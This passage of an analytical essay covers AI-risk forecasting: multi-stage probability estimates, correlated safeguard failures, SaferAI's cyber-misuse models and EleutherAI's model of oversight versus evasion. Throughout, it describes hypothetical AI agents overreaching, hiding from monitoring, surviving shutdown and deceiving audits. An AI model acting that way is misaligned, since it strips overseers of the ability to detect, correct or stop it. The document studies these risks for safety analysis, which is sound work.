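However, this depends on how the forecaster came to hear of the incident. In the UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs, an agent could have stayed within bounds, so the fact that it didn't is informative. METR's chart, by contrast, includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. If every case on a list has completed stage 1 by design, a case drawn from the list would have done so whether safeguards were weak or strong, and the ratio of 11 becomes 1. Only the failure at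 stage 2 still counts. The probability of weak safeguards then falls to 0.32, and the next attempt's chance of completing the path falls from 0.046 to 0.029 instead of rising to 0.077. (The length of the list may be informative too, but only to someone who knows how many attempts produced it.)

The lesson from an incident applies to the next attempt only if the shared cause persists. If an agent escaped because one test was misconfigured, and the company has since fixed it, the next agent faces different conditions. A company-wide habit of leaving agents unmonitored is more likely to last.

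### When one stage makes another less likely

Stages can also have *negative dependence*, where completing one makes another less likely. The probability of completing the whole path is then lower than the product of the stages' individual probabilities.

Suppose that half of all developers give agents broad permissions but respond well to emergencies, while the other half restrict permissions but respond badly. At the first kind of developer, an agent has a 0.55 probability of completing each of stages 1 and 2, and a 0.05 probability of completing each of stages 3 and 4. At the second kind, these probabilities are reversed. Every stage still averages 0.3, but the probability of completing the whole path is 0.55² × 0.05², or 0.00076, at either kind of developer. That is about a tenth of the 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, that independent stages would give. An agent that completes stages 1 and 2 is almost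 certainly at a developer that handles emergencies well, so its probability of completing both remaining stages is 0.005, compared with an average of 0.153 across all developers.

Negative dependence can also arise because people react to near misses. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) expects early failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He mentions that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the US. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, expects a much weaker response. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he calls the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicts that governments still won't stop the riskiest virus research. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling but again cites the reaction to Chernobyl and Three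 Mile Island.

The same incident can have both effects. An overreach is evidence of weak safeguards, which make later stages more likely, but it may also prompt the company to strengthen them, which makes later stages less likely. Without estimates of both effects, a forecaster can't tell whether multiplying the stage probabilities as if they were independent gives a result that is too high or too low.

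### Barriers that fail together

Engineers have dealt with shared causes for decades, because backup equipment is of little use if whatever disables the main system disables the backup too. They call this *common-cause failure*. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, perhaps the most widely used way to calculate it is the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model splits each component's failures into a share β that comes from causes common to all the components and a share 1 − β that is independent. For two barriers that each fail with probability p,

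P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If two barriers each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause that defeats both, the probability that both fail is 0.001 from the common cause plus 0.000081 from separate failures that coincide, or about 0.00108. That is about 11 times the 0.0001 expected if the failures were independent. Adding more barriers that share the common cause hardly lowers the probability, because the 0.001 remains.

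| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column levels off at βp because, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out, the model assumes that a common cause always disables every barrier. That assumption is too pessimistic for causes that would disable only, say, two barriers out of ten.

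In near-miss analysis, the same arithmetic means that once one of the two barriers has failed, the probability that the other has failed too is 0.00108/0.01, or about 11%, rather than the 1% expected if they were independent. When NRC assesses a deficiency at a nuclear plant, it therefore also adjusts the probability of a common-cause failure among the redundant components. It has found that this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the risk.

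Engineers have no precise way to determine β in advance. The international safety standard IEC 61508 uses a checklist of 37 questions about matters such as physical separation and staff training. The checklist gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of a safety system and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. An older checklist gives values from 0.1% for the best-scoring systems to 30% for the worst. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the newer checklist's questions are ambiguous and its scores look arbitrary.

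These values come from physical equipment, so there is little reason to think they suit AI safeguards. A monitor built on the same language model as the agent it watches could share most of the agent's blind spots. Many of the conditions engineers look for when identifying common causes of failure, such as shared design, software and staff, are normal inside an AI company.

The basic model also assumes identical components. When they differ, engineers sometimes use the geometric mean of their failure rates, which works only if the rates are similar. Suppose monitoring fails 10% of the time and shutdown fails 0.1% of the time. The geometric mean is 1%, so with β at 10% the model again gives a probability of 0.00108 that both fail. But that probability can't exceed 0.001, the probability that shutdown fails. Checking the result against the bounds catches this error.

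Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods of making AI systems safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. The paper compares seven methods with seven conditions under which a method might fail and tentatively concludes that the methods share many of these conditions. One is a developer's unwillingness to give up performance for safety, which could cause several otherwise unrelated methods to fail at once.

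An unreliable method may therefore be more useful than a reliable one if it fails for different reasons from the methods it is combined with, as Dung and Mai argue. In the example with two barriers, replacing the second with an independent one that fails 5% of the time, five times as often as the original, lowers the chance that both fail from 0.00108 to 0.0005.

### Two estimates built from stages

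Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that by 2070 power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. The estimate uses six premises, each conditional on all the earlier ones.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
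| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

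Carlsmith asked readers to treat the result of about 5% as very tentative. With low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to above 10%.

Even certainty about the first two premises would not justify a revision that large, because the remaining four multiply to 9.9% if nothing else changes. The rest of the increase could come from more pessimistic estimates for the later premises. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith wrote that he had been thinking about revising premise 5, because a trillion dollars of damage and a complete loss of power might be more correlated than his 40% implied. Changing only that premise to 60% would raise the original product to 7.7%.

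In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply ten probabilities to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI will do almost all valuable work as cheaply as people, which they take to mean $25 an hour. Five of the probabilities are for technical and industrial steps, such as better algorithms, cheaper computing and enough chips, and their product is about 1.1%. The other five are the chances that regulation, caution by AI systems, war, pandemics and depressions don't prevent the outcome. Their product is 38%, which makes the overall estimate 0.4%.

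The authors acknowledge that a method like theirs is bound to give a small number. They defend it by arguing that their steps don't assume one technical route and that their probabilities are conditional. For example, because they assumed the earlier steps had happened, they gave higher probabilities for both rapid factory construction and war than they otherwise would have.

If the ten figures are conditional probabilities and are correct, 0.4% is the right estimate for that route and already accounts for dependence. If they are closer to marginal probabilities, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 16%, the probability of the least likely step. The dispute is therefore about how well each figure accounts for the earlier steps having already succeeded.

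### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, named this kind of error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which warns against listing many stages, giving each a probability and presenting the small product as a forecast. His main example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same logic gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets gave him 74% at that point, and he went on to win the nomination.

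One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting estimate may have been reasonable. He objects to the reasoning and names three separate errors, which need different remedies.

#### Marginal probabilities used as conditional ones

A shared cause can explain the gap between 25% and 74%. Suppose Silver had thought it equally likely that Trump was a strong candidate, with an 86% chance at each stage, or a weak one, with a 14% chance. Every stage would still have had a marginal probability of 50%. But the chance of passing all six would have been 20%, and after four successes the chance of passing the last two would have been 74%. The 86% and 14% were chosen to match the market, so they aren't evidence of what Silver should have believed. The example shows only that someone could accept his 50% for every stage and still reject his 2% chance of passing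 all six.

People who know the rule can still estimate conditional probabilities badly. Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds far less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Soares adds that if the first few stages of a prediction come true, some underlying force is probably driving all of them, so the later probabilities should become very high. They should rise, but they approach certainty only if the shared cause nearly guarantees the later stages. In the example with weak and strong safeguards, the conditional probabilities rise from 0.30 and level off at about 0.55, because even weak safeguards block each stage 45% of the time.

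The estimate for 2043 may contain an error of this kind. It includes a 30% chance that war prevents the outcome, largely because China might invade Taiwan, which produces many of the world's most advanced chips. But in an earlier step, chip production has already expanded enormously. If much of that expansion happened outside Taiwan, a war there would do less damage, and the conditional chance that war does not prevent the outcome should be higher than 70%. But even removing the risk of war entirely would raise the total only from 0.4% to 0.6%, so the result depends much more on how closely the five technical steps are linked.

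The usual remedy is to model the shared cause explicitly. Carlsmith suggests that if Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, the forecast should have included that as a premise and also allowed for him winning without being one. The forecaster then multiplies the stage probabilities within each case and averages the results, as in the safeguards example. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian networks can represent such dependencies, whereas some simpler cyber-risk models treat their variables as independent.

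#### Routes left out

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the probability of one route to the outcome, but there may be several routes. The probability of the outcome is at least that of the most likely route and at most the sum of the probabilities of all the routes.

If nobody were watching the agents in the safeguards example, stage 2 would be unnecessary and the probability of the outcome would be 0.083 instead of 0.046.

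Carlsmith says his product is a lower bound, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. Soares, whose estimate is far higher, also thinks some of the risk lies outside the premises.

Omitted routes matter most when the product of the probabilities is tiny. Suppose there is a 3% chance that something not on the list, such as a government crash programme, makes up for whichever of the ten steps would otherwise fall short by 2043. The estimate then rises from 0.4% to 3.4%. The same route would barely change an estimate of 40%.

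Sometimes there is only one important route to an outcome. Yudkowsky most harshly criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would probably fail. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he saw no significant alternative to the route he had analysed and put the probability of physical revival at under 0.1%. He had also said in a footnote that his probabilities were conditional. Listing stages doesn't in itself show that someone has overlooked other routes or failed to use conditional probabilities.

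#### Estimates pulled toward the middle

People are reluctant to give very high or very low probabilities. Soares points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving each stage a probability of about 50% will end up with an overall probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ for n stages, or 1.6% for six and 12.5% for three. He worries that Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which lies between these, reflects the number of premises more than the evidence.

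To test whether using six premises had lowered his estimate, Carlsmith restated his argument with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was 4.6%, slightly lower than before. This was only a partial test, because he was already used to the six-premise version and the new estimate was not independent of it. Soares's own estimates multiplied to 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he suspected that both were too low.

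Carlsmith also restated the argument positively, as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and put the probability of avoiding it at about 95%. Soares objects that this is the same calculation, because it still assumes that one false premise is enough for survival. He thinks a better check would be to list what must all go right for humanity to survive. His example has three conditions at 50%, 75% and 60% (not his own estimates), which gives survival a probability of 22.5%. Anyone who accepted both lists would put survival at 22.5% and catastrophe at about 5%, although the two should add up to 100%. Carlsmith answers that survival probably doesn't require all three conditions, which is the objection about omitted routes applied to survival.

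Cautiously moving each stage's probability toward 50% can lower or raise the product. If six stages each have a true probability of 95% and a cautious forecaster says 80% for each, the product falls from 74% to 26%. If four stages each have a true probability of 5% and the forecaster says 20% for each, the product rises from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 625. For the four-stage path, someone who puts stage 4 at 10% merely to avoid sounding overconfident could be exaggerating the risk.

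A simple consistency check is to split a stage in two, or merge two stages into one, and see whether the total changes. If it does, at least one of the estimates is wrong, but the check doesn't show which one. It also won't detect a bias that affects both versions equally.

### A newer case with a near miss in it

The dispute has since continued over an estimate that includes a near miss among its stages. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of extinction or permanent loss of power from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that people don't shut AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI can then defeat humanity.

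He argued that he was conditioning properly on the earlier stages. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he was still making all three errors. Harms also mocked taking an outside view, a rough guess based on general experience, at every stage. Splitting a risk this way can produce an alarming estimate instead of a reassuring one. For example, someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each year of a century, because 99% sounds reasonable, will conclude that it has a 63% chance of dying out over the century.

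The 2.6% could be too low even if the estimate for each stage is right on its own, because the middle stages may depend on one another. If ordinary training has failed to align these systems, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, and better methods are more likely to fail as well. Raising the second 30% to 60% for this reason would double the total to 5.2%. Systems that remain misaligned after every attempt to align them may also be good at hiding their aims, so there may be no obvious near miss for people to react to. Raising the 40% to 60% as well would give 7.8%.

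Harms also lists routes to disaster outside the five stages, including human misuse of AI, to which the blogger gives 8%. By the rule for combining routes, the chance of disaster through either misuse or the five stages is between 8% and 10.6%. Misuse contributes more to that estimate than all five stages do.

### When multiplication is sound

Multiplying the rates for each stage gives the right answer when each stage's rate is measured only among cases that completed the earlier stages. Kaufman gives the example of conversion funnels, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. Suppose 10,000 people visit a website, 1,000 put something in their basket, 300 of those begin to pay and 200 of those finish. The conditional rates are 10%, 30% and about 67%, and their product is 2%, which matches the 200 out of 10,000 who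 finished. The steps depend strongly on one another, since people who fill a basket are more likely to want the goods, but the later rates already reflect this.

Multiplying marginal probabilities is also right when the stages are independent. Someone with a 90% chance of picking each of ten unrelated locks will open all ten only 35% of the time. *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses people's failure to multiply in such cases, the opposite of the mistake Yudkowsky describes, and suggests that his analysis may help explain it. In ordinary life, early successes often are a sign of later ones, so people may assume the same when the stages are independent.

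Carlsmith illustrates an argument that calls for multiplying the probabilities of its stages with a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. But he adds that if the person did win the lottery, one should start to take whoever made the prediction more seriously. So even in a case that suits multiplication, if the first stage unexpectedly happens, that is a reason to re-estimate the probabilities of the later stages.

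For the four-stage path, AISI's simulated network attacks come closest to funnel data, because a run that reaches a late step has usually got through the earlier ones. No similar data exist for a real rogue deployment. The shutdown drills proposed earlier could supply part of these data if they began with agents that had already hidden from the company's normal monitoring. The chain rule requires the rate at which shutdown fails after the company has lost track of what is running, and a drill on agents that the security team is already watching would instead measure how often shutdown fails in general.

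## Risk models with dependence, timing and feedback

For most AI harms, nobody has the data to calculate the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, gets these probabilities from experts and turns them into an estimate of yearly damage. It has so far applied its method mainly to cyberattacks by people using AI, a different pathway from the four-stage one.

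### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected damage from one type of attack as

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success.

The method has six steps.

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. The lists that SaferAI used for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, of which it modelled nine.
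2. Break each scenario into the four factors above, and the attack itself into the steps it requires.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose benchmarks whose tasks resemble the steps.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

SaferAI tested its expert review of the baselines by sending one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which shows that he wasn't simply approving whatever he saw, though a test of one reviewer is small.

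In the fifth step, which is the unusual one, experts estimate probabilities based on the hardest task a language model can solve. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model is to succeed in writing a particular piece of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve from benchmark performance to probability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot, tried this on a single probability, which was 25% without AI. The experts thought current models raised it slightly.

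For each estimate, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms has ten factors, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

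For probabilities, SaferAI fits a Beta distribution to each expert's answers. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a related distribution called PERT, whose mean is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6.

If the most likely number of attackers is 20, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 90, the mean is 30. The long upper tail raises the mean above the most likely number.

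The Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Using one expert at a time preserves some dependence between the factors, because the simulation multiplies each expert's estimates before averaging across experts, as in the earlier example with weak and strong safeguards.

The method accounts for dependence in two other ways. All the estimates depend on the benchmark score, which acts as a shared cause, and experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one succeeded. Conditioning on the previous step is exact only if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones. Otherwise, it misses some of the dependence. In the safeguards example, conditioning on only the preceding stage would give 3.9% for the whole path instead of 4.6%.

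Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't model how an attack's chance of success affects the number of people who attempt it. More people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed.

### Results for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage at two levels of AI ability. The first is that of the best models of October 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks on the benchmark Cybench and 12.5% on the harder BountyBench. The second is that of a hypothetical model that can solve every task the study used from both benchmarks.

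With the 2025 models, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing by amateurs had the largest increase. Expected damage rose again at the higher level of ability. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. If AI raises the number of attackers by 50%, attempts by 50%, the success rate by 60% and damage per success by 20% (invented figures), expected damage rises to 4.3 times its original level. Murray and colleagues calculate each factor's share of the increase by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In this example, the success rate accounts for 32% of the increase, attackers and attempts for 28% each, and damage per success for 12%.

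In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Part of this reduction is probably an artefact of the estimation method. For most scenarios, SaferAI used a language model playing five cybersecurity experts instead of human experts, and the model sometimes gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. For example, if the model raised the most likely number of attackers from 20 to 22 but gave a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 30, the PERT mean would fall from 30 to 22.

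SaferAI compared the experts simulated by a language model with real ones on the ransomware model for smaller firms. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower, and the real experts expected a much larger increase in total damage. The real experts were not entirely reliable either, since one gave a value for a factor with AI that was a third of the baseline.

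The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. The lower level of AI ability is also out of date, because Claude Mythos Preview has since done far better on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the Cybench score.

The models make testable predictions. Murray and colleagues expect that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more "double extortion" attacks, in which criminals encrypt and steal a victim's data. Security firms should be able to see the increase. However, the ransomware group Cl0p has been moving from double extortion to theft alone, so the prediction could fail because criminals changed tactics, even if AI helped them as much as expected.

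### A network for the four-stage path

A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. SaferAI uses a simple network with benchmark scores at the top. In a separate paper, Jackson and colleagues propose a more ambitious one for deciding when an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold. Crossing it would trigger a response such as a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. Defences are also variables in the network, so the estimated risk falls when they improve.

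An example network for the four-stage path, with invented numbers, has two causes: how good agents are at hiding and how strong the company's monitoring is. There is a 10% chance that agents are good at hiding and a 50% chance that monitoring is weak. Stage 1 has a probability of 30% regardless of these causes, and each later stage requires the one before it.

| Agents good at hiding | Monitoring | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
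|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Yes | Strong | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| No | Weak | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| No | Strong | 30% | 1% | 1% |

Multiplying along each row and then averaging the products, weighted by the rows' probabilities, gives 0.15% for the whole path. Averaging each column first and then multiplying the averages gives 0.05%.

Suppose an audit now finds agents that have completed the first three stages. The forecaster uses this evidence to update the probabilities of both causes by Bayes' rule.

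| Evidence | Probability that agents are good at hiding | Probability that they would withstand shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.9% |
| Stages 1 to 3 completed | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same, and monitoring was weak | 27% | 6.1% |
| The same, and monitoring was strong | 85% | 17% |

If monitoring was weak, that partly explains why nobody noticed the agents, so the forecaster has less reason to think they are skilled. Statisticians call this "explaining away". If monitoring was strong, skill is the more likely explanation. So if a company proves after such an incident that its monitoring was good, people should be more worried about the agents. A regulator who ordered an audit whenever the last column passed 10% would order one only when monitoring was known to be strong.

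The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure, such as the 1% in the bottom row for stage 3, the chance that unskilled agents slip past strong monitoring. If it were 10%, the 17% would drop to 8%, and the regulator would not act.

Larger networks need many more such numbers. A variable with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, one with five causes needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop. An incident may lead a company to improve its monitoring, which makes the next incident less likely, but the network can't have an arrow from incidents to monitoring and another back. Modellers can represent this feedback by giving each month its own copy of the variables, so that January's incidents affect February's monitoring, but they then have to estimate how each month affects the next.

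### The case for fewer parameters

Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, a language model that is useful for writing malware can probably also help the malware evade detection.

The number of possible correlations grows faster than the number of parameters. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters give ten pairs, and the ten factors in SaferAI's ransomware model give 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as a practical reason to use few parameters, and warn that modelling the dependencies may add quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

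A forecaster who suspects that one shared cause dominates can estimate how strongly it affects each of the ten factors, instead of estimating all 45 pairwise correlations. This works badly if there are two causes, such as monitoring and skill at hiding, but it is still better than assuming the factors are independent.

The experts at the workshop behind the paper favoured building several models with different assumptions and comparing their results. The comparison can show which assumptions matter, but if all the models treat parameters as independent, their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right. The paper also notes that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only a fraction of possible scenarios. A threshold meant to guarantee safety needs an upper bound.

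### A preprint on loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026 applies the assumption of independence to loss of control. It estimates a 12.8% probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. It uses a "bow-tie" diagram, which has threats on the left, the loss of control in the middle and the consequences on the right, with barriers between each stage and the next.

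The calculation multiplies the starting probability of each of six threats by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then adds the six results. Deceptive AI, for example, has a starting probability of 20%. The three barriers against it fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, so it contributes 2.7 percentage points to the total.

The inputs come from published estimates, often indirectly. The 60% failure rate for containing an AI rests partly on accounts of informal experiments in which a person playing an AI tried to talk a human guard into letting the AI out. Other values come from Carlsmith's report and from surveys on the chance of catastrophe. The preprint cites the result's agreement with expert estimates as support, but similar estimates went into the calculation.

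The interval is far too narrow. The simulation draws every input independently, so a high value for one tends to cancel a low value for another. Setting all the inputs on the left side to the low ends of their stated ranges would give a total of about 4%, and setting them all to the high ends would give about 30%. Even the preprint's sensitivity test, which moves only the six starting probabilities together, gives a range from 8.2% to 17.9%.

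The calculation also treats the barriers as independent. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their failure rates allow, the total at the central values would rise from about 12% to 38%. The assumption that the threats never overlap matters much less, since treating the threats as independent would lower the total by less than one percentage point.

The preprint also gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if control is lost, and concludes that later barriers would limit the damage. But its formula has already multiplied each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by 12.8% to remove that factor gives about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds up six consequences. The 1.85 is therefore not evidence that a loss of control would be mild.

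### How dependence changes dates

Dependence affects both whether and when a path is completed. Suppose a path has three stages, each with a constant hazard rate and an average waiting time of one year.

If each stage can start only after the previous one has finished, the path takes three years on average. If all three run in parallel, the average is 1.83 years. That is a third of a year until one stage finishes, another half a year until a second does, and another full year until the last. If a single event completes all three at once, the average is one year.

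| How the stages are related | Average time | Complete within 3 months | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 3 years | 0.2% | 8% | 58% |
| In parallel | 1.83 years | 1.1% | 25% | 86% |
| One shared event | 1 year | 22% | 63% | 95% |

The average times differ only threefold, but the chance of completion within three months differs about a hundredfold. The early probabilities matter more than the average time when deciding how soon to strengthen monitoring.

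The four stages of the path happen in order, but adding up their waiting times would be misleading, because agents that have the necessary abilities and opportunities might go through all four in days. Most of the time passes while those conditions develop, which can happen in parallel. For example, the ability to survive a shutdown can develop before the first case of overreach. One new model could also supply several abilities at once, which is closer to the last row.

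Uncertainty about the general pace of progress matters even when the stages happen in sequence. Suppose there is an equal chance that every stage takes six months on average or that every stage takes 18 months. Three stages still take three years on average, but the chance of finishing within one year is 18%, compared with 8% if each stage were known to average one year.

### When incidents change the defences

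These calculations assume that hazard rates stay constant as incidents occur. But an incident may lead a company to repair the fault, add monitoring or pause its tests, and the past rate is then no longer a good guide to the future rate.

Suppose incidents begin at a rate of four a month, and after each one the company makes a repair that lowers the rate by 10%. The first ten incidents take about 4.2 months, an average of 2.4 a month. By then the rate has fallen to 1.4 a month. A forecaster who used the average would overestimate the following month's incidents by at least 70%.

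A pause, by contrast, reduces exposure without necessarily making the agents safer. If a company stops its tests for two months and changes nothing else, the incident count falls to zero and then returns to its old level. Counting incidents per hour of testing would avoid mistaking this drop for an improvement in safety, since there are no hours to count during the pause.

Attackers and agents can adapt too, and Jackson and colleagues object that most current models show only one attack against one fixed defence at a single point in time. They suggest updating the models often or simulating individual attackers and defenders, but workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

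If a company fixes only the misbehaviour it detects, the remaining agents may increasingly be ones that are good at escaping detection. A forecaster then needs a model in which misbehaviour and monitoring continuously affect each other.

### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has built such a model. It describes a period in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building new ones. The model divides this work into cooperative work, which helps humans oversee the next generation, and uncooperative work, which makes the next generation harder to oversee or correct.

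| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q_u, q_c | Uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI work |
| q_h | Human work relative to AI work |
| b, s | Misbehaviour that developers know about but haven't fixed, and misbehaviour they have fixed |
| e | Ways for misbehaviour to escape detection |
| k_cu, k_hu | "Leakage", the share of cooperative AI work and of human work that produces uncooperative AI by accident |
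| k_uu | How well uncooperative work reproduces itself, relative to cooperative work |

The central equation is

q_u′ = γ (F_u/F − q_u), with F_u = (1 − O_fix)(k_cu q_c + k_hu q_h + k_uu q_u).

F_u/F is the uncooperative share of newly produced work, and q_u moves towards it at a speed set by γ. New uncooperative work comes from leakage and from existing uncooperative work, minus the fraction O_fix that developers have learned to prevent. The prime marks the rate of change as AI labour grows, not per year, and one unit is the time in which total AI labour increases 2.7-fold.

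Two fractions describe monitoring:

O_obs = (b + s)/(b + s + e) and O_fix = s/(b + s + e).

The variable b is the share of misbehaviour that developers can see, and s is the share they have fixed. Cooperative AI and human work adds to b, and repairs move problems from b to s. Uncooperative work adds to evasion, e, which also grows without deliberate effort because larger and more automated systems are harder to check. This creates a feedback loop in which uncooperative work increases evasion, evasion reduces repairs, and fewer repairs lead to more uncooperative work.

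A simplified version shows why repairs matter so much. Leave out human work, let both kinds of AI work reproduce equally well, assume that repairs turn uncooperative work into cooperative work at no cost, and hold the fixed fraction at f. With leakage k, the uncooperative share settles at

q_u = (1 − f)k / (1 − (1 − f)(1 − k)).

With leakage of 6%, roughly EleutherAI's central estimate, fixing 40% of misbehaviour holds the uncooperative share at 8%, fixing 20% holds it at 19%, and fixing 10% holds it at 35%. With no repairs, the uncooperative share eventually reaches 100%, because work leaks from the cooperative side and none returns.

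In the full model's central estimate, the uncooperative share of AI work starts at 5%, half of it visible, and settles at about 25%. This share is not the probability that humans lose control. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. Tripling the monitoring or making repairs at six times the rate would keep the share below 10%.

That central estimate assumes that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour tended to reproduce itself, the share would end up at about 1.5%. The model includes the feedback between monitoring and evasion but leaves out policy responses, such as the pauses and new rules that an incident might prompt.

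### What could be measured

Developers can directly observe only O_obs × q_u, the rate of visible misbehaviour, which is about 2.5% in the central estimate. To estimate the true rate, EleutherAI proposes keeping old models and testing them again with newer audits. Suppose the audit at a model's release finds misbehaviour in 2.5% of tasks, and later audits of the same model find 3.8%, 4.6%, 4.9% and 5.0%. If the results level off there, the true rate was probably about 5%, which would mean the first audit caught about half of the misbehaviour.

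EleutherAI found some support for the first part of this pattern in Anthropic's published model reports, where newer audits of the same model found more misbehaviour. Testing whether the amount found levels off would require a longer series of audits. The method produces estimates late, and it requires developers to save the models, the audits and the conditions in which the models worked. Leakage and self-reproduction are even harder to estimate. EleutherAI hopes to infer them partly from the true misbehaviour rate, but it expects self-reproduction to change over time, which would make late estimates less useful.

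One objection is that deceptive systems would distort the observations, so the visible rate could stay flat or fall while the true rate rises.

EleutherAI replies that the distortion is "diluted and delayed". It is diluted because new uncooperative work adds only a little to the many ways misbehaviour already escapes detection. It is delayed because uncooperative systems take time to develop new methods of evasion, and developers can still see some of what the systems do during that time. A sudden rise in misbehaviour should therefore usually show up before the systems learn to hide it.

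In EleutherAI's simulations, the rate of visible misbehaviour is a useful but weak signal of how the future turns out. About 35% of simulated futures end well. That share rises to 60% if visible misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI work equals human work, and falls to 29% otherwise. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the simulations meet that condition. For every good path, there is also a bad one whose visible misbehaviour rate stays within two percentage points, so a clean record can't establish that things are going well.

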